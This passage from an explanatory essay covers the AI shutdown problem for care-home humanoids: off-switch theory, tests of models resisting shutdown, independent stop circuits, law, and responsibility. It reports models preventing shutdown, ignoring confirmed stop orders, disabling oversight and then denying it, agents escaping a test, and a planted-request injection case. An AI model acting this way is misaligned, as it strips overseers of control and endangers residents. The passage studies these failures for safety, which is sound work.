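$$\text{make a press less likely: } 0.95\times 9+0.05c = 8.55+0.05c$$

Interference scores higher if $c$ is below about 3.7. If the robot could instead raise the chance of a press to 60 percent, also by giving up 1 point, it would score $3.6+0.6c$, which beats leaving the button alone if $c$ is above 11. A robot with too large a reward for being switched off would therefore try to make that happen, and frightening the staff might be the quickest way.

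When $c$ is between 3.7 and 11, the robot leaves the button alone, but only because interfering loses it a whole point. As that penalty falls towards zero, the safe range shrinks to a single value, 10, which is the value of the delivery. Setting $c$ to the delivery's value, a method called *utility indifference*, makes the robot indifferent to the button. On a real robot, somebody would have to keep the reward matched to the value of every task. An indifferent robot also has no reason to report a broken button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements.

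The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems that generalize the difficulty. Each depends on technical conditions, such as the system thinking at least one step ahead.

Under the conditions of his first theorem, a system that ranks the button staying unpressed above its being pressed will try to prevent a press, and a system with the opposite ranking will try to cause one.

The second theorem suggests that a useful system will usually have such a preference. For example, a robot might make zero to five deliveries in either a short shift that ends with a stop or a long shift that doesn't, and prefer more deliveries to fewer in each kind of shift. That gives 36 possible pairs of a short shift and a long one. If the robot's ranking is complete and consistent, each short shift can tie with at most one long shift, so the robot can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other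 30 or more, it will prefer one shift to the other.

The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose a robot would give up five deliveries this morning to make eleven this afternoon, and that it ranks an idle afternoon equal to being switched off at noon. It must then also prefer making no deliveries this morning and eleven this afternoon to making five this morning and being switched off at noon. It would therefore give up its whole morning's work to avoid being switched off. Perez points out that the qualities that make a system useful, such as patience and the ability to distinguish finely between options, can thus strengthen its incentive to interfere.

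Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts these proofs but disputes what follows from them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes with the request, whereas Thornley's first theorem describes a system nobody has asked to stop. A request gives the system evidence that carrying on may be harmful. If the system gives any weight to what people want, it also has a direct reason to comply.

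Thorstad also objects to the drawbacks of the remedies. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple simulated agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent has no reason to resist being stopped, but it also has no reason to keep itself running when that would be useful. A humanoid with literally no such preference might be as likely to let its battery run flat as to recharge it.

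### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the *off-switch game* on the idea that a request carries information. In the game, a robot doesn't know whether an action is good. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is about to help a resident out of her chair. The action is worth +10 if she is ready and −20 if she is dizzy and falls. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that she is ready.

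$$\text{act: } 0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times(-20) = -2$$

$$\text{switch off: } 0$$

$$\text{defer to a faultless person: } 0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is best because the person allows the good lift and blocks the bad one. A real nurse makes mistakes. If she is wrong a quarter of the time in either direction, deferring is worth

$$0.6\times 0.75\times 10 + 0.4\times 0.25\times(-20) = 2.5$$

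which is still better than acting. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the resident is ready, it expects 8.5 from acting and only about 6.9 from deferring, so it acts without asking.

With these payoffs, one can work out how confident the robot must be before it stops deferring.

| How often the person is wrong | The robot prefers to act above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| Never | No level short of certainty |
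| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |

A tired supervisor makes more mistakes, so a robot that tracked her error rate would have less reason to defer late in her shift. Deferring less is reasonable only if the robot's own confidence is justified. Suppose it is 95 percent confident that it is right when the true probability is 60 percent. Acting then brings −2 on average, while deferring to the same fallible nurse would have brought 2.5. In this game, the overconfident robots that people most need to overrule have the least reason to defer.

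Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection two years earlier. A system may be uncertain about what people want but follow a fixed, mistaken rule for finding out. In their example, a system maximises people's inner satisfaction and investigates whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would still resist being turned off, because its rule doesn't count the programmers' alarm as evidence that the rule is wrong.

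The basic game also assumes that the robot has no private information. But in a care home, the robot might detect a tremor in the resident's arm that the nurse can't see on her screen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that in such cases, giving either side more information can make the robot defer more or less under the best joint strategy. So a maker can't assume that better sensors will make a robot more likely to wait for a person.

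Since deference depends so much on the numbers, a designer might prefer a rule that no number can outweigh. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the machine can block a stop, cause one or leave the decision to a person. They require blocking to be the worse choice whenever the person wants a stop. As Perez explains, no ordinary penalty guarantees that. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the robot would block a stop for a task worth 1,001. The robot has to rank its options by compliance first and use the task score only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match.

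This solution works only if the robot can stop without endangering anyone nearby, and a humanoid may be holding up a resident when the order comes. A strict version could also be impractical. If the robot had to put even the smallest change in its chance of receiving a stop order above every errand, it might refuse to enter any room with slightly weaker Wi-Fi.

### What tests have found

In a 2026 test described in Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model steering a robot dog acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 physical and 52 of 100 simulated trials. The robot was not a humanoid, and the set-up was not a commercial control system. With only ten physical trials, the true rate in physical conditions could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The test shows that such behaviour is possible in a moving machine, but not how often a care home should expect it from a product.

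Researchers disagree about the cause. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a related software test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was partway through some maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. It complied at once in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions warned it in advance that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When they also explained how to comply and that this took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The team counted even looking at a file before complying as a failure.

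The team concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They called the danger an accident risk and didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. On the simulated robot dog, Palisade Research found that explicit instructions reduced but didn't eliminate the behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since the systems and the wording differed. Google DeepMind had already tried clarified instructions from an earlier Palisade software study in its own set-up, where they worked less well than the instructions it had written itself.

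One reader replied that the instructions had only outweighed the model's reasoning, and that this reasoning would still lead it to avoid shutdown when nobody had thought to forbid it. The cause matters to the engineer who has to fix the problem, but it matters less to a resident, because a robot that keeps lifting her after the nurse says stop hurts her just as much if it has only misread its priorities. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of about three in 1,000. If 1,000 robots each received five stop orders a day, that rate could mean 15 failures daily.

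*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and asked seven current models to respond, 63,000 times in all. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some carried on even after the check confirmed the request, and gave unfinished work as the reason.

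Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the check. In some, they planted a stop request in a file that the model read while working, and the right response was to ignore the request. The table shows the results for one set of tasks.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine stop, with check | Ignored or refused a genuine stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
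| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Models that reliably stopped for their operator also tended to stop for anybody when they couldn't check who was giving the order. Perez reports a worse case, in which a software agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. Anyone within reach of a humanoid ought to be able to stop it, so a care home could tolerate some unnecessary stops. Lasting changes need proof of identity, because otherwise any passerby could retrain the robot.

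These tests covered text and code, not movement. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would also have scored as fully compliant. Still, a maker could use the same method on a humanoid's planning model by inserting stop requests into recordings of past deliveries. This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to be near a moving robot.

Thorstad finds the evidence that AI systems resist shutdown too thin to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Most of it comes from a few artificial tasks, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. But he doesn't contest that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will. For a 60 kg robot beside a frail person, that is enough to justify a stop that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

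### A circuit the AI cannot reach

Perez points out that a model only produces output. Ordinary programs turn that output into action, and people can stop the action there whatever the model produces. On a humanoid, the natural place to do this is the separate safety controller between the policy and the motors. If the AI cannot change that controller's program or settings, or block its signals, the controller can stop the motors whether or not the AI accepts being stopped.

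An inspector can test whether the stop works independently of the robot's AI by tracing the wiring, checking which programs are allowed to write to the controller, and pressing stop while the AI is commanding a movement. She should also test a remote stop, because a humanoid can walk away and could cover a button with its hands. The controller must be able to lower the robot without a fall, and without relying on the AI.

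Such a circuit ensures that people can stop the robot, but it does nothing about errors that nobody notices. If the planning model records a skipped medicine round as complete, the staff have no reason to stop the robot. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, and cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied doing so. A care home can partly guard against this by checking the robot's reports against something the AI doesn't control, such as a sensor in the medicine cabinet.

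A halt doesn't change what the robot has learned, either. If engineers retrain it on a reward that penalizes every stop, they may teach it to avoid stops by taking the back corridor. The circuit also can't undo harm done before the signal, such as a blow from a fast-moving hand.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has reasons to resist its makers and then restrain it, because a system smarter than its makers might find a way round any barrier. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. The objection is serious for such a system. But for the humanoids on sale in 2026, engineers can build and inspect an isolated stop circuit now, whereas nobody yet knows how to prove that a language model is corrigible. A maker should also train and test the model for corrigibility, but the safety of the stop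 shouldn't depend on the result.

### The law of stopping

Even a stop button that works perfectly needs someone to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but one case can't prove that the campaign worked.

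Perez therefore argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and that lawmakers who ask only for a "kill switch" leave most of it undecided. The law should settle what people can physically stop, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. They are harder for a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the accident people fear, so trained operators must shut it down in a set order. A humanoid resembles both, because anyone in the room may need to stop it, but it must come to rest in the right sequence.

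Perez adds that with AI systems, control is spread among several companies and the machine itself may resist being stopped. The care home might halt one robot while the maker's cloud service sends another on the same errand. As evidence that such resistance now happens outside the laboratory, Perez cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents got around the limits placed on them, but Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and Perez doesn't describe them defying an order to stop.

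The argument has support beyond that incident. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was mostly technical for physical harms and mostly a lack of legal authority for harms such as fraud. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, and the models' coding needs checking. Still, the pattern fits the restaurant in Cupertino, where the staff had the right to stop the dancing robot but no quick way to do it.

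Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at every point where a halt is possible, emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on, and access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. The proposal also includes backup channels and ways to contain the damage if a stop fails.

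For a care home, the lack of a rule about restarting the robot may matter most. A nurse can stop the robot at night, but unless someone has decided who may restart it and what they must check first, the next shift can switch it back on.

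## Meaningful human control and who answers for the robot

A humanoid with a reliable stop circuit and software that never resists correction can still hurt someone while nobody is watching it. Somebody then has to explain the injury, pay for it and prevent the next one. But if nobody was controlling the robot at the time, it may seem unfair to hold any particular person responsible.

The kind of control that would make this fair is usually called *meaningful human control*. According to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The most influential account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018).

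### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control takes more than a person's presence. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she has too little information and too few options to control much. They also argue that the person in control need not be close to the robot in time or space. A designer can control what a robot does next year if two conditions hold.

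The first condition is *tracking*. The robot's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that if either had been different, the robot would have acted differently, in the right way. A machine can do well in tests and still fail this condition by relying on the wrong feature of the world. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

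The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the robot must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Suppose a woman of 82 lives with a humanoid that her daughter rents. She has a tremor and needs several seconds to get a firm hold on a cup. Overnight, the maker installs a new policy on all its robots to speed up handovers. At breakfast the robot holds out her tea, detects her fingers on the cup and lets go half a second later. The tea scalds her leg. The remote operator, who oversees ten robots, is busy with another.

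The maker had trained the new policy on recordings of its own employees, who grip a cup as soon as they touch it. The robot therefore learned to let go on contact, whether or not the person had a grip. The policy did respond to one human reason, the maker's wish for faster deliveries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to follow the reasons of designers or lawmakers over those of the person using it, so whether the robot was under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons are relevant. That is easy to decide here, since nobody would claim that saving a few seconds justifies a scald. It would be harder if the woman wanted her tea hot and her daughter had asked for it lukewarm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their theory doesn't settle such disputes.

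Tracing requires looking at each person in turn.

| Person | Understood the new policy? | Expected to answer for an injury? | Could have prevented this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trained it | Largely | No, she assumed operators would catch problems | Yes, by testing it on people with weak hands |
| Manager who approved the update | No, he saw only the average time saved | No, he considered it routine | Yes |
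| Remote operator | No, nobody told her about it | Yes | No |
| Daughter | No | To some extent | Only by refusing the update, if the maker allowed that |

The robot also fails the tracing condition, because nobody listed in the table both understood the policy and expected to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

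The maker could have met the condition by requiring one person to study the tests before approving each update, knowing that she would answer for injuries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that operators must check beforehand whether a system lets them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. Operators can't make these checks when an update arrives unannounced at two in the morning.

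On this account, people can be in control of a robot that no one is watching, but they do most of the work of controlling it before it acts. The account is less helpful to an inspector because it sets no threshold for how reliably a robot must respond to people's reasons. Its only guidance is that the threshold depends on the setting, and that a care robot should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

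### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument can be set out as six premises and a conclusion.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only for what she could control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The programmer of a learning machine doesn't write its behaviour line by line, and can't read it off the finished neural network.
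3. If the machine keeps learning after the sale, its surroundings shape it in ways that the maker can't predict.
4. Learning by trial and error involves errors, so the maker can't eliminate them all.
5. Users often can't supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
6. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
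7. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of his examples, a household robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The maker didn't program the gallop and the parents didn't ask for it.

The scald fits this argument only partly. No engineer could have found the rule "let go on contact" by reading the network, so the premise about programmers holds. But the maker trained the policy centrally and froze it before installing it, and could have tested it on people with tremors. The premises about learning after the sale would apply better to a robot that kept adjusting its grip in the woman's kitchen. A maker whose robot doesn't learn after the sale therefore has a weaker excuse.

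The usual reply is that people chose the risk. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace his responsibility to his decision to drink. The same reasoning traces responsibility for a robot's actions to the engineer who released a policy she couldn't fully predict, the manager who approved it, and the company that gave one operator ten robots.

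Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He says that a statistic about a machine's overall performance doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle the question of responsibility. That seems to dismiss the statistic too quickly when a maker controls a large fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that the maker's tests show one scald in 100,000 handovers, and that 10,000 robots each make five handovers a day. The maker should expect about 180 scalds a year. It can't know who will suffer them, but it has decided to accept roughly that number.

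The reply is weaker when applied to the daughter and the operator. The daughter knew little beyond what was in the advertisements, and the operator worked the shift she was given. Choosing a risk makes a person responsible only if they understood it and had a real alternative.

The reply may not cover every case, even for the maker. If the maker had tested the policy thoroughly, warned its customers and kept the risk reasonably low, a scald might be nobody's fault. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes. The law can also impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of fault. So the woman can receive money, an explanation and a safer robot even if nobody deserves blame.

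### Blame for the nearest person

After accidents, people usually find someone to blame, though it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the system's reputation.

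Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one crucial tank, and the operators relied on another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Elish argues that the coverage concentrated on the operators and largely left out the people who had designed and managed the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

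In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Crash investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. She could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

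The operator in the tea example had less power than that. On the queueing figures used earlier, about 73 percent of calls from ten robots would reach an operator who is already busy. Being free wouldn't have helped her either, because a surprised supervisor needs about a second and a half to react and the robot let go after half a second.

Yet her contract may make her responsible for the safe operation of all ten robots. An employer can check whether such a clause is fair by listing the injuries it covers. For each one, the operator must have enough time to see the danger and a control that would prevent the injury. Otherwise, she could be blamed for an injury she had no power to prevent.

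### What a recorder can settle

After an accident, the people involved often disagree about what happened. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a hypothetical case in which an elderly woman lies on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot never called for help. The proposed remedy is an *ethical black box*, a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft standard for it.

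Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out events in a warehouse where one man wore a powered frame on his arms. Two investigators who hadn't seen the script then interviewed the witnesses and studied the recorder, which saved twelve readings once a second.

The investigators found two accidents. In one, a box fell on the wearer's face. Every reading had dropped to zero when it happened, so they concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. In the other, a colleague fell during a scuffle and accused the wearer of pushing him. The recorder showed no arm movement, but a fault had kept it from saving the muscle sensor data, so the investigators couldn't be sure whether the wearer had pushed him. Complete data might have shown a push, but probably not whether it was intentional.

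A good recorder on the tea robot would show which policy was running, how hard the woman was gripping, when the robot let go and whether it called for help. One reading a second would be too slow, because it would miss a half-second event half the time. The operator's screen needs a recorder too, because otherwise nobody can check what the operator could see.

Finding out why the robot let go is harder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision, which may be true of software that reasons in explicit steps. But a learned policy contains a vast number of numerical settings, and an investigator can't read any of them as "the woman has hold of the cup."

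Investigators can still test whether the update made the difference by feeding the recorded images and forces to both the old policy and the new one. It did if the old policy holds on to the cup and the new one lets go. For this test, the maker has to keep the old version, and the recorder has to save the random noise from which many policies start each movement.

Whether ten robots were too many for one operator, and whether half a second was a reasonable delay, are judgements about the company's decisions. The evidence for them is in test reports, staffing plans and testimony, not in recorder data.

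People may also be less candid if investigators are looking for someone to punish. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes how aviation separates safety investigations from blame and liability so that staff will speak openly. An operator who rarely looks at half of her robots is more likely to admit it if her employer can't discipline her for saying so. But the injured woman then needs some other way to get the facts for her claim. The recorder also intrudes on her privacy, because one that can show how she held the cup will have filmed her at breakfast every day.

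### Does autonomy rule out supervision?

Matthias gives an economic reason why supervision and autonomy conflict. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but if each machine had its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The same is true of a home robot with a full-time supervisor.

Liu and Xu also argue that autonomous systems act faster than people can react, and often in ways people can't understand. They propose letting AI decide alone in low-risk routine work, requiring human supervision at moderate risk, and limiting AI to assisting a human decision-maker when the risk is high.

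A care home could let its robot fold laundry alone but require a person's approval each time it lifts a resident. Serving tea falls in between, and for such tasks the scheme relies on a kind of monitoring that people do badly. Sorting by task is also crude, because an arm movement that is harmless over an empty table is dangerous near a face.

The conflict is real for supervision during a movement. It is weaker for control in general, which people can also exercise through testing, limits and updates. So instead of asking operators to react faster, a maker can limit the robot to what they are able to supervise. If a person must be able to stop the robot within a distance $d$, and the total delay is $t$, its speed must satisfy

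$$v \le \frac{d}{t}$$

If a remote supervisor takes the 1.87 seconds estimated earlier to respond, an arm 0.3 m from someone's face could move at no more than 0.16 m per second, or less once braking is included. A 0.6 m reach would take nearly four seconds, which most people would tolerate. Walking 10 m at that speed would take about a minute, which would be much more annoying, so a maker would need to apply the limit only near people. Even then, the limit would work only if the supervisor were watching that robot.

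Limiting the robot's scope would have prevented the scald, but a speed limit would not have, because the robot only had to open its fingers to cause it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can preserve control by arranging the surroundings so that the machine rarely meets a situation it can't handle, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. In the home, the robot could put the tea on a side table or serve it in a cup with a lid, so that it wouldn't have to judge anyone's grip.

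### Is it wrong to want full control?

All of this assumes that more control over a robot is better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions that assumption when the robot resembles a person.

1. It is wrong in itself to want complete control over another person.
2. A robot that looks and behaves like a person can represent one, even if it has no mind.
3. Acting out something wrong on a representation of a person can itself be morally troubling.
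4. Wanting complete control over a humanlike robot is therefore at least symbolically troubling.

Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he isn't claiming that control wrongs the robot. He also accepts that a humanoid outside human control might be unsafe. He advises either not making robots humanlike without a strong reason, or controlling them in a way that makes clear that it would be wrong to treat a real person like this. He contrasts such control with self-control, which people admire. If a hospital's AI is an extension of the hospital's own actions, controlling it is a kind of self-control.

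Others regard robots simply as tools. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British principles of 2010, has argued that people own robots and should not treat them as persons. On this view, a nurse stopping a humanoid is no more troubling than a cook switching off an oven. Under those principles, a robot's machine nature should also be transparent, so people who hold this view can agree with Nyholm that makers shouldn't disguise a tool as a person.

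The two positions differ over whether the symbol matters when everyone knows the robot is a machine. It might matter if children who order a humanlike figure about all day become ruder to people, but that is a claim about behaviour that would need evidence. The symbol is hard to avoid in a legged robot that drops to its knees for safety when someone comes close.

The safety case for control is much stronger than the symbolic case against it. A falling humanoid can break a person's hip, and it would be perverse to accept that risk to avoid an unpleasant image. Nyholm's argument gives makers a reason to change the robot's face, voice and manners, but not to remove its stop button.

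Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, worries that a machine with a fully humanlike moral psychology might be conscious and have interests of its own. It might then be entitled to rights like ours, and people and machines would each be obliged to limit their control over the other. Building such a machine to accept every correction could wrong it. This is no reason to give up control of a robot whose software has no such psychology.

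### A face that invites trust

The human form may also make people slower to use the control they have. Lemaignan and colleagues argue that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures trigger the habits people use to read each other's intentions. People may therefore trust the robot before it has proved reliable and delay stepping in when it malfunctions.

Lemaignan and colleagues argue this point without testing it, but older experiments support parts of it. Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. People lost trust less readily when the adviser was more humanlike. That would be harmful with a robot, because people most need to lose trust in it when it starts making mistakes.

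Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off Nao, a small humanoid, after a session with it. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on. Thirteen of those did, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea. This shows that a robot's words can delay a correction, but it doesn't show that a robot's shape has the same effect.

People can also trust a robot too much when it doesn't look human. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm in which a wheeled robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. A 2011 review by Peter Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance affected trust far more than attributes such as its appearance. So the human form probably worsens a problem that other robots also have, but it's unclear by how much.

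Lemaignan and colleagues want makers to show a robot's limits and uncertainty. The tea robot could say it can't tell whether she has hold of the cup, and keep its grip until she answers.

The human form also has advantages. Supporters argue that buildings, tools and jobs suit the human body, so a robot with that shape can do many kinds of work without expensive alterations. Lemaignan and colleagues question the wider enthusiasm for humanoids, but they accept that some robots for autistic children benefit from looking human. A human shape can also make correction easier, because an operator can move the robot's arms by moving her own. This isn't automatic, though, as XPENG's operators had to match the robot's pose before taking over.

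Most of these advantages come from the arms, hands and legs. Except in uses such as autism therapy, they don't require a face that seems to care or a voice that asks people to leave the robot on. A maker could measure the face's effect by staging the same fault on two robots that are identical except that one has no face, and timing how long people take to press stop.
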